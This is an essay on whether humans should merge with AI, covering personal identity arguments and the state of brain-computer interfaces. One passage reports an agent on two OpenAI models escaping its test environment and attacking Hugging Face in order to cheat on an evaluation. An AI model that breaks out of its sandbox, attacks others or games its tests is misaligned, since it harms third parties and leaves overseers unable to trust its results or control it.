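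Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, made a similar argument in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He expects everyone to have AI assistants that can do the work of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thinks the resulting flood of information and invention would overwhelm an unaided brain, so augmentation is probably the only way to keep up. Ball focuses on removable devices, such as earphones that read brain signals. He says a better way of using software might also be enough, because writing changed how people think without surgery. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace.

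Ball sees the threat to people who refuse to merge more clearly than Phoenix does. He expects those who merge to outcompete the rest, "perhaps comically so", and concludes that governments will eventually have to protect anyone who opts out. He also distrusts regulation, especially early regulation. Acting on both views would be hard, because if governments wait until most employers expect their staff to wear the device, a right to refuse it may offer little protection.

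### Would merging make anyone safer?

Merging humans with some AI systems would leave others separate, and those could still be dangerous. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Giving every OpenAI employee an implant would not have prevented this. Supporters of merging can answer that not every AI system has to be merged with a human, because augmented humans might be able to police the rest. That is a sensible answer, but it works only if a person joined to an AI system can match an AI system that has no person slowing it down.

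Governments could instead forbid anyone to build superhuman AI that stays separate from humans, perhaps through Altman's worldwide coordination. But they would have to inspect data centres everywhere to enforce the ban, and if they could do that, they could also forbid superhuman AI altogether. Altman's argument starts from the claim that nobody can prevent superhuman AI. Ball, who doubts that such controls are feasible, points out that any hard limit would commit governments to using force anywhere in the world to control the spread of software.

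Connecting an AI system to a person's brain does not improve the system's aims. If the system is trying to manipulate her, direct access to her brain will help it. The best reply is that the same access might help the system learn what she wants. Ball suggests that AI with enough access to brain data could express a person's wishes better than she can, which would be useful because people often give vague instructions and regret the result. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Altman himself wrote that the algorithms behind social media feeds "clearly understand your short-term preferences" when explaining how they exploit people.

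Altman could say that he meant a successful merge, in which the AI cares about people. In that case, people are safe because the AI cares about them, and developers have to make it care before anyone merges with it. Altman put those steps in that order in 2025. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom SoylentNews also quotes, calls the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted" and wants AI that promotes human flourishing instead.

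Altman also assumed that AI would want to be dominant. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models that attacked Hugging Face did not set their own goals. They were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. But an AI system can be dangerous without being ambitious. As Steve Omohundro pointed out, more resources help with almost any goal, and these models attacked another company merely to do well in a test. This is a strong reply to Jackson, but it supports only a weaker form of Altman's premise, in which AI systems harm people who are in the way of some other aim. It gives less support to his conclusion that merging is the best chance of survival. If the danger comes from the goals people give AI and the means it uses to reach them, developers can change the goals, restrict the means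 or decline to build the system, which makes merging at best one more option.

It is also unclear why joining two species would end their conflict. Humans are one species and have fought one another for dominance throughout recorded history. Allies stay together because they share interests, and two countries whose citizens had merged with rival AI systems might share very few. Altman could reply that humanity has survived all its wars so far, but none of those wars had superhuman AI on both sides.

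### Are these people accelerationists?

None of these five uses the accelerationist label to argue for merging. The label fits Musk's stated views worst. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but that July he launched his own AI company, xAI. Phoenix also calls the AI race between companies and countries dangerous, though he thinks asking how to slow AI down misses the deeper problem.

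Altman met half of the definition in 2017, because he thought nobody could stop the process, but he asked for coordination rather than speed. Kurzweil comes closer to meeting it, because he believes each technological advance speeds up the next. He answered the open letter by saying its terms were too vague to be practical and that advancing AI has great benefits for medicine. Unlike Land, he wants this progress for the sake of people, and he expects them to be there to enjoy it.

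Ball shares the effective accelerationists' suspicion of regulators and has said he is cheering for the people developing brain interfaces. But he also expects the growth of machine intelligence to need artificial limits at some point, and he has seen no evidence that anyone in charge knows when limits will be needed or what they should be.

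## Would the person who merged with a machine still exist?

People who recommend merging as a way to survive AI assume that the person who merges still exists afterward. If the process ends one person and creates another with the same memories, merging is a form of replacement, and nobody can honestly offer it as survival.

A cochlear implant raises no real doubt about whether its owner still exists. The doubt grows as machinery takes over more of the brain's work, and it is greatest with uploading, which leaves nothing of the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. If he is right, a light merger would leave a person alive but unable to keep up with AI, and keeping up would require a merger she might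 not survive.

Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious, and then whether it would be the same person, since a conscious upload could still be somebody else.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described gradual brain replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). In his scenario, a robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull, measures the top layer of her brain and writes a program that imitates it. She can press a button to switch between the program and the living tissue and check whether she notices a difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient opens her eyes in a new one.

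In Chalmers's version, each tiny robot attaches to a single neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it. He assumes the imitation is perfect, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals the neuron would have sent. This is a large assumption, and it would be false if neurons did anything a computer cannot calculate.

Chalmers considers three things that could happen to the patient's consciousness. It could vanish at one step, but then a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. It could fade, so that halfway through she might see only in black and white while still praising the sunset and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because she would be reasoning normally and yet be completely wrong about her own experience. The remaining possibility is that her consciousness stays as it was.

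People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain are blind but sincerely insist that they can see, which is called Anton syndrome. However, their thinking is disturbed in other ways, and they walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would function perfectly. His argument gives a good reason to expect that a perfect replacement would be conscious, but much less reason to expect the same of an imperfect one, which is presumably what a company would sell first.

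Chalmers also predicts that doubts will fade once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right that they will fade, but engineers would have designed the replacement parts to produce normal behaviour, so the behaviour would not show whether anyone was still having experiences. Philosophers who hold that only living tissue can be conscious could accept that the relatives behaved normally without changing their minds.

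### What makes someone the same person over time

On the bodily account, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, and exists as long as that organism or brain stays alive. On the psychological account, a person exists as long as their memories, intentions and character continue, with each stage causing the next. Moravec and Ray Kurzweil favour a version in which a person is a pattern of information and processing, whatever the pattern is made of. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes when flowing past rocks in a stream, which persists while the water changes.

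| Account | An implant in a working brain | Gradual replacement of the brain | An upload that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | She survives | She dies, though it is hard to say when | She is the original, and the upload is someone else |
| Psychological continuity | She survives if her memories and character carry on | She survives if the result is conscious | Both continue her mental life, so the account needs a further rule |
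| Pattern | She survives unless the implant changes the pattern too much | She survives if the pattern does | Both count as her, which is impossible if they are two people |

The last column causes the most trouble. If the original and the upload were both the woman who went in for the scan, they would have to be the same person as each other, yet one has a biological body and the other does not. One possible answer is that she continues as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The upload is then her only if the original is gone, so an upload who believed that she was the patient would be wrong if the old body were still alive. It is strange for someone's survival to depend on what happens to a separate body.

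Philosophers disagree about whether the person would still exist. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34% leaned towards a psychological account of personal identity and 17% towards a biological one. Respondents also considered a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, which 38% called survival and 31% called death. When the survey was repeated in 2020, roughly twice as many respondents called uploading death as called it survival.

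Chalmers explains the division with two arguments that reach opposite conclusions. In the first, a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and creates an upload, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, lives on. BioDave has Dave's body, friends and house, so it is natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. Killing BioDave would not turn the copy into Dave. Destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain, would therefore kill Dave.

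In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with perfect silicon circuits every month for 100 months. Replacing 1% presumably doesn't end his existence. If he is the same person after each month as he was before it, he is still Dave after 100 months. The surgeons could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, so Dave survives that too.

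The second argument resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes a man bald but losing all of them does. Perhaps Dave fades away gradually. Chalmers answers that ordinary people would then fade away too, since their brains replace their own matter over the years. This is not fully convincing, because a living cell renews itself with the same kinds of molecules, and most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. Someone who thinks people are organisms can reasonably say that replacing the cells with silicon is different. The step about speed also works in reverse. If slow and instant replacement don't differ in principle, anyone who is sure that instant replacement kills Dave should conclude that slow replacement does too.

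Chalmers is fairly confident people would survive gradual uploading and says he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow body. He leans towards thinking they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it.

### Parfit on what matters

The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry about the wrong thing when they ask whether they would still exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a woman's brain into a different new body. Both people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, since they are two people, and picking one would be arbitrary. But it also seems wrong to say that she has died. If only one half had lived, most people would say that she survived, and it is hard to see how she could have died because the other half lived too.

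Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuation of someone's memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. He called this relation R, and it can hold between one person now and two people later. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for someone who believes people can survive uploading and has to explain a case in which one Dave becomes two. It leaves open which Dave would own the original's property.

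Parfit's view is less helpful to people who want to merge than it first appears. A person can have many or few direct links to her future self, such as remembering a particular afternoon or still meaning to finish a book. An eighty-year-old has few such links with herself at five, although an unbroken chain of them joins the two. A merger that made someone a thousand times more intelligent would presumably change most of what she knew, wanted and found interesting. Chalmers thinks she would survive even a complete overhaul if each stage followed reasonably from the one before, but on Parfit's view very little of what matters might be left. This need not be a tragedy, since we don't treat growing up as a death, but it would make merging an odd way to protect oneself.

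### Schneider's argument that merging could be suicide

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider doubts that merging with machines would be a way to survive. The book begins with a shopper in 2045 at the "Center for Mind Design", which sells upgrades such as "Human Calculator" for mathematics and "Hive Mind" for experiencing the inner thoughts of loved ones (Library of Congress, 2025). Schneider asks how many of these the shopper could buy and still be the same person.

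Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from the book, gives Schneider's main argument. If microchips cannot support consciousness, a patient who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with chips would end her conscious life. Even if chips can support it, too many changes might produce a different person. Schneider told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that she suspects researchers will eventually be able to test whether chips can be conscious. However, no test of a chip would show whose consciousness it was.

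She illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he comes out of the scanner still ill. The android has his memories and will live on, but Jake is "still doomed". Schneider concludes that having the same pattern can't be enough to be the same person. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as Jake does when he leaves the laboratory. The android fails this test, so uploading doesn't save anyone. In another interview with Nautilus, she called uploading "suicide".

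A follower of Parfit would reply that Jake's story shows only that the android isn't identical to him. Most of what Jake cared about, including his plans and affections, will now continue in the android for a long time. Jake's horror is understandable, and most people would share it. This suggests that they care about more than Parfit thought they should, though it doesn't prove that they are right to.

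Schneider's extra condition also rules out less than she says. She writes that it would exclude any kind of uploading, but gradual replacement can put the new circuits exactly where the neurons were, without the patient moving. *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, objects that she has no principled way to separate uploading, which she thinks people would not survive, from small enhancements, which they presumably would.

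Schneider has also tried to address slower mergers. *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"*, a news item about her opinion piece in the Financial Times, describes her use of a Greg Egan story in which everyone receives a chip, "the jewel", at birth. By adulthood the jewel has learned to copy its owner's thoughts and behaviour exactly, and people eventually have their brains removed and let it take over. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be the same person as its owner.

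The jewel seems worse than Chalmers's procedure because it is a complete second mind running beside the first. But each of Chalmers's tiny robots also learns to copy a neuron before replacing it, so the patient has a very small jewel for every neuron. The two procedures differ in how much they switch over at once. If that difference matters, a merger made through small changes with long gaps between them is safer than one big operation, as Chalmers believes. If it doesn't, Schneider's worry applies to both procedures.

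Schneider argues that people who merge with machines might end their lives without knowing it, so "suicide" is not quite the right word. She calls herself a transhumanist and does not oppose enhancement. Her argument shows that those who promise survival are relying on a disputed theory of what a person is, but it does not show that merging kills people.

### If phones are already parts of the mind

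Chalmers helped develop a very different view, on which merging began long before computers. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant turned the shape inside the player's head, people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

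Clark and Chalmers make the same argument about beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. They count the notebook entry as a belief because Otto constantly relies on the notebook, can easily consult it, automatically trusts it, and wrote the address down after accepting it as true, though they are less sure that the last condition is necessary. They conclude that Otto himself extends beyond his skin.

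In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail these tests. Personal AI systems might do better. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, quotes an interview in which Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I." *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clark and two co-authors argued in 2025 that language models which retrieve stored documents are structured similarly to an extended mind.

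Margondai and colleagues think chatbots usually fail the condition about trust. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people ought to check a chatbot, because its wrong answers can sound confident. A sensible user therefore consults it as she would a knowledgeable colleague. A chatbot also produces sentences its user has never thought of, whereas Otto's notebook contains what he wrote. For this reason, *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept, somewhere between intention and extension, for writing and drawing with generative AI.

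The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A walking stick helps someone walk without becoming a leg. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers still disagree about this, but argues that a company which disrupts a system people think with owes them a good justification either way. This seems right, and it matters more if Clark is correct, because companies with their own interests would then own the parts of people's minds that are in their phones, as Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* points out.

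The extended mind thesis offers little support for uploading, although it makes merging look ordinary. Clark and Chalmers accept that conscious experience may depend entirely on what happens inside the head. Otto also survives the addition of a notebook because the rest of him is still there. In later work quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark says that the living organism, especially its brain, remains the core of an extended mind. The fact that people still exist after coming to rely on phones is therefore no evidence that they could survive the removal of that core.

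*Extended Cognition and the Internet* suggests that the arrangement could also be reversed, with a machine at the centre and people as its extensions. This could happen without anyone dying, but the people would then serve the machine as a notebook serves its owner.

### The end of a species and the death of persons

Émile Torres objects to merging even if it goes as planned. In The Nation in July 2026, Torres described uploaded minds that would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories so easily that one mind would blend into another. Torres would classify them as a new species, "digital posthumans". In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres concludes that the merge Altman called humanity's best case would make *Homo sapiens* extinct. Altman wants humans and AI on one team, and AI cannot become biological, so Torres reasons that humans would have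 to become digital.

This reads too much into Altman's proposal, in which merging could also mean putting electrodes in our brains or becoming close friends with a chatbot. People and sheepdogs work on one team without being one species. A woman with electrodes in her brain is still human, and her children would be too. Torres has better evidence about Altman's own wishes. In 2018 Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains so that someone can upload them later. If the bodily account is correct, that plan will leave him dead, and any upload will be a different person with his memories.

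If everyone uploaded, Torres would be right that the human species had ended, because software is not a kind of animal. But the end of a species is different from the death of its members. The human species has outlived everyone who was alive in 1850, for example. Everyone now alive might survive a gradual upload, in which case *Homo sapiens* would end without a single death. That would be nothing like a massacre, though people could still reasonably regret it because there would be no more human bodies or births.

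Torres's strongest point is about the people who don't upload. Many would refuse, and Torres doubts that the technology's owners would let everyone who wanted to upload do so. If those left behind then lost their livelihoods or their lives, that would be a catastrophe whichever theory of personal identity is correct.

Some writers use "merger" for something that doesn't involve any individual's survival. *Instrumental succession* (2026) argues that humans and AI are already merging because language models consist of human concepts and values in another material. Even if that is true, it would not help anyone who hopes to live longer. A woman's diaries preserve some of her thoughts after her death, but nobody thinks they keep her alive.

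Torres (2026) observes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who look forward to posthumans reject the kind of succession Richard Sutton accepts, and want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Whether this is possible depends on which account of personal identity is correct. If Schneider is right about uploading, the beings they hope to become would be their successors.

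## How closely can brains and computers be joined today?

Brain implants can now let a person who cannot move or speak operate a computer, or talk at up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants leave the brain in place, so Schneider's worry about survival doesn't arise. According to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026), only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials.

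### From electrode to word

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. An implant's electrodes pick up the spikes of nearby neurons as tiny changes in voltage, which the implant sends to a computer. A program called a decoder then matches the pattern to what the person is most likely trying to do. Engineers train the decoder by asking the person to attempt a known movement or sentence and recording the brain activity that goes with it.

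A person using a brain implant to control a computer usually has to try to move, even if nothing moves. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that let two people type by attempting to use their paralysed fingers. Electrodes recorded signals from the precentral gyrus, a strip of the brain that controls movement, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Software turned the signals into letters, and a language model corrected the result. One participant typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences.

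Speech systems record the brain's instructions to the lips, tongue and larynx instead. The decoder estimates which of the 39 basic sounds of English the person is attempting, and a language model picks the words. If the signal fits "bear" and "pear" equally well and the sentence began "I ate a ripe", the model will choose "pear".

This correction can also hide a failure. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports on a system that reads brain activity with a scanner outside the skull. When one volunteer typed a sentence beginning "cars are not allowed", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Because the output is good English, a listener would have no reason to doubt it.

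Decoders also lose accuracy over time, because electrodes shift slightly and the signals change. Neuralink's participants used to spend about ten minutes a day recalibrating theirs. New software that the company trained on more than 50,000 hours of their brain activity cut this to about ten minutes a week for some of them, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

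### Writing to the brain

All of these systems read from the brain. Writing to it means making neurons fire, usually by passing a small current through an electrode, and this is much harder to do precisely. A decoder can misread many neurons and still find the right word, because it combines hundreds of signals and the language model helps correct errors. But a current activates whatever cells are nearby, including some with unrelated functions. Nobody knows which neurons would have to fire, and in what order, to teach someone a French word.

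Writing signals to the brain works best where nerves already carry simple signals from the senses. Many people learn to understand speech through a cochlear implant, which has only about twenty electrodes. Deep brain stimulation eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease with steady pulses that carry no message.

Focused ultrasound can also excite or quiet neurons through small changes in pressure. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single 20-minute treatment, aimed at part of the brain's reward system, reduced cravings for up to 90 days in people addicted to opioids. If the result holds up, it could help many people. But the treatment changed what the patients wanted, which is a little worrying for anyone hoping to merge with AI, because engineers may learn to alter people's desires long before they can add to their knowledge.

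### What each kind of device can detect

| Device | Where it sits | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Inside the outer layer of the brain | Spikes from single neurons, to within about a thousandth of a second |
| Surface array | On the brain or the membrane covering it | The combined activity of thousands of neurons under each contact |
| Blood-vessel device | In a vein beside the brain | Combined activity, blurred by the vessel wall |
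| Ultrasound | Over the skull, or under it | Changes in blood volume, in spots about 0.1 mm across, over 1–2 seconds |

Penetrating electrodes give the most detail, but only about a tiny area. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) claims that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph is developing a rival technology, but its limit is well above what a rough calculation gives. If each electrode picked up ten neurons, 1,000 of them would cover 10,000 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, or about 0.00001%.

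Surface arrays give less detail but can be very stable. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement) who used one to give six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. Surface arrays can also be fast. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives a record of 78 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, which a surface array produced.

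Ultrasound covers far more of the brain, but it detects neural activity only indirectly, through the extra blood that flows to active neurons. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, notes that the blood responds over one or two seconds. A person speaking at ordinary speed says roughly three to five words in that time. A faster scanner would not help, because the delay is in the blood vessels. Zhang also reports that systems that both read and write with ultrasound are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

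### What people have done with implants

Brain implants have quickly become better at decoding speech. In a Stanford trial published in 2023, a woman with ALS communicated at 62 words a minute, but the software got 23.8% of the words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports much better accuracy in a man with ALS who used his implant at home for nearly two years, with no researchers present. He averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right. Only he knew what he had meant to say in his own conversations, so he rated those sentences himself, marking 92% as at least mostly correct.

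Neuralink has reported a higher speed for one participant in its speech trial, who reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in the first week of use, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). This is an early result, and the figure is the company's own. People speak at about 160 words a minute and type on a smartphone at about 36.

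Paradromics, a Texas company, implanted its device in its first long-term participant in June 2026. She is a Michigan woman in her sixties whose motor neuron disease has made her speech very hard to understand. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used the device to talk with her grandchildren by telephone. The company quotes two of her replies that the software decoded exactly as she intended. This is encouraging, but two replies are far too few to establish an error rate.

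Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. In the usual test, a person selects one highlighted square at a time from a grid of N squares, and the score is

log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time in seconds

Chip.pl reports that one Neuralink participant has reached 11.32 bits per second. On a grid of 1,025 squares, where each correct selection is worth 10 bits, that would be slightly more than one correct selection per second. Neuralink claims that this beats most able-bodied people, whose average with a mouse it puts at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). This is a remarkable achievement for someone who cannot move his hands. But the claim compares Neuralink's best participant with an average mouse user, and Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods.

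Many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled out of the brain, and only 39% of the electrodes in the second patient worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The company says it has since improved the signal and has recorded no serious harm from the device, which it has now implanted in more than 30 people. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide evidence for an application to sell the device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that this is not approval of the implant itself.

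Synchron, a New York company, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons pass a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes up through the jugular vein until it lies beside the part of the brain that controls movement. In a US trial of six people with severe paralysis, the device caused no deaths or lasting disability in the first year, and in 2025 a man with ALS used his to operate an iPad. But the signal is coarse. *Think Fast*, by Synchron's competitor Paradromics, implies an estimate of one or two bits per second, which is enough to choose items from a menu but much too slow for conversation.

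Chinese teams are testing several designs. In a trial that began in Shanghai in 2025, a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident learned within weeks to play chess and racing games with a penetrating implant. Another team used a surface array to decode Mandarin from a patient with epilepsy at about 50 characters a minute, identifying about 71% of syllables correctly. Chip.pl reports that a Chinese brain implant has entered the country's health insurance system. If so, China is ahead of the United States in making implants part of ordinary care.

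### Inner speech

Attempting to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, so researchers have also tried to decode words that people only imagine saying. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports a study with four participants that decoded imagined sentences in real time, at best getting about three in four words right from a large vocabulary. Imagined and attempted speech produced very similar activity in the motor cortex, which makes the decoding possible but also means a device could pick up words its user meant to keep private.

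The researchers could decode some of what participants said to themselves while counting or recalling a sequence. They then showed two ways to prevent this. One trains the decoder to ignore imagined speech, and the other keeps it locked until the user silently says an unusual password. Both safeguards worked well, but the user has to trust whoever controls the software to leave them on.

Results also differ a great deal from person to person. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, researchers recorded from a different part of the brain while two people silently said one of eight words. The software identified the word 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

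### What Merge Labs has shown

Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, has so far shown mostly a plan, not a device. Its website says it will connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, transmit information by ultrasound and avoid implants in brain tissue, according to TASS's *Финансируемая OpenAI компания хочет «объединить» мозг и компьютер без чипа*. One of its founders, the Caltech scientist Mikhail Shapiro, has engineered cells to make tiny gas-filled protein shells that ultrasound can detect. A similar approach might avoid the delay caused by the blood's slow response, but it would probably require genetically altering a person's neurons.

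The human results behind Merge Labs come from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that two of the company's other founders helped start. Infobae reports that Forest used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. This falls far short of identifying what a person heard. Avvenire reports that Merge Labs is inclined to put hardware under the skull, where bone will not distort the ultrasound. That would require surgery even if the device did not enter brain tissue.

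### Has an implant made a healthy person more capable?

No published trial has shown that a brain-computer interface makes a healthy person more capable. The implant trials are for people with paralysis or other serious illness, and they measure success by how much of a lost ability returns. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) discusses implants for healthy people as a future possibility.

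The nearest evidence comes from memory research. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the brains of 25 people with epilepsy whenever software predicted that they would fail to memorise a word, and the patients' recall improved by about 15%. But they already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so the stimulation may have made up for a deficit.

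Meta's nine volunteers were healthy, but its system got 39% of their words wrong on average. They also had to type every sentence to produce the brain activity that the scanner recorded, and the keyboard captured their words more accurately.

Neuralink has connected an implant to an AI system. In a prototype, a man with ALS can silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task, and Musk's chatbot Grok then operates the computer for him. This is a fairly literal merger of a brain with AI. It could give him back much of his independence, though a healthy person can get almost the same service by talking to her phone.

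### Would a faster connection help?

People who expect implants to go beyond restoring lost abilities often assume, as Musk does, that the slow link between people and machines holds people back. *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces (Pugnet, 2026), calls this "the bandwidth problem". AI systems keep becoming more capable while people still direct them through keyboards and screens, and Pugnet thinks people will lose control unless they find a faster connection.

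Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a December 2024 paper, which estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second in a wide range of tasks. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so an expert typist who types 120 five-letter words a minute produces about 10 bits per second.

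Zheng and Meister's estimate holds even when finger speed is not a factor. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Champions who solve the cube blindfolded memorise it in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits per second, before making a turn. The eyes take in roughly a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of them. On this basis, Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant.

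In a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that this estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone who trips on a kerb adjusts dozens of muscles in a fraction of a second without choosing to. Counting these adjustments would give a much higher figure, which matters to anyone designing a robotic arm. It is less relevant to the bandwidth argument, because people can't use these reflexes for deliberate tasks such as drafting a contract.

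Paradromics has measured data rates of more than 200 bits per second through its brain implant in sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep and identified the tones from the animals' brain activity. The sheep did not have to decide anything, so the test measured how much information the electrodes can pick up, not how fast an animal can think. Paradromics estimates that human speech carries about 40 bits per second. If the implant works as well in people, it will carry information about five times as fast as speech.

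By a rough calculation, a language model produces information about ten times as fast as a person speaking. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. If a language model writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and each carries 4 bits, it produces 400 bits per second.

This comparison overstates people's speed relative to the machine's. Coupé's figure accounts only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the figure of 4 bits per token assumes that the whole preceding text helps predict what follows. At 160 words a minute, and four tokens for every three words, a person speaks about 3.6 tokens a second. At 4 bits per token, that is about 14 bits a second, so the machine is about 28 times faster.

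Suppose a woman thinks about a problem for ten minutes and explains her answer in one. An implant ten times as fast as her voice would cut the explanation to six seconds. The whole job would take 10 minutes 6 seconds instead of 11 minutes, a saving of 8%. An infinitely fast implant would save 9%. The job takes T + B/C, where T is the time she spends thinking, B is the number of bits in her message and C is the speed of the channel, so raising C does not reduce T.

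The same is true of information coming in. A language model can write 750 words in ten seconds, but she needs about three minutes to read them. Sending them straight to her brain in ten seconds would help only if she could understand them that quickly.

The man who used his speech implant at home communicated 1,960,163 words. At 56 words a minute, that would take about 580 hours, or 15% of the more than 3,800 hours he used the device. He spent some of the remaining time controlling a cursor and presumably some of it listening to other people. Still, even though he depended on the implant to talk, he did not need its full speed most of the time.

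Pugnet is right that people may lose the ability to supervise AI, but more bandwidth would do little to prevent this. Indicating a choice among 1,000 plans takes 10 bits, which a person can send in about a second, but working out which plan is best might take a month.

A faster connection between brain and computer would help people who already know what they want but are slow to express it. A designer who can picture a chair may need an hour to draw it, and a direct connection might save most of that hour. This is plausible because scientists can already use brain scans to make rough reconstructions of pictures people are looking at. The connection would speed up her work without making her a cleverer designer. Musk hopes for a megabit per second, which is about 88,000 times Neuralink's present record. That record is only about three times the 3.7 bits per second that Stanford researchers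 reported in 2017.

### Bostrom's objections

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. His first objection was the risks of surgery, such as infection and bleeding. This objection has weakened for patients, because surgeons have now implanted devices in many more people and some devices go in through a vein. It still holds for healthy people, who would face the same risks for much less benefit.

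He also argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, which is safer and easier to upgrade. This argument has become more convincing because people can now talk to an AI system.

In his version of the bandwidth argument, Bostrom wrote that sending the brain more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved as well. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a great deal of specialised tissue for making sense of them. The recent trials have produced no evidence against his argument.

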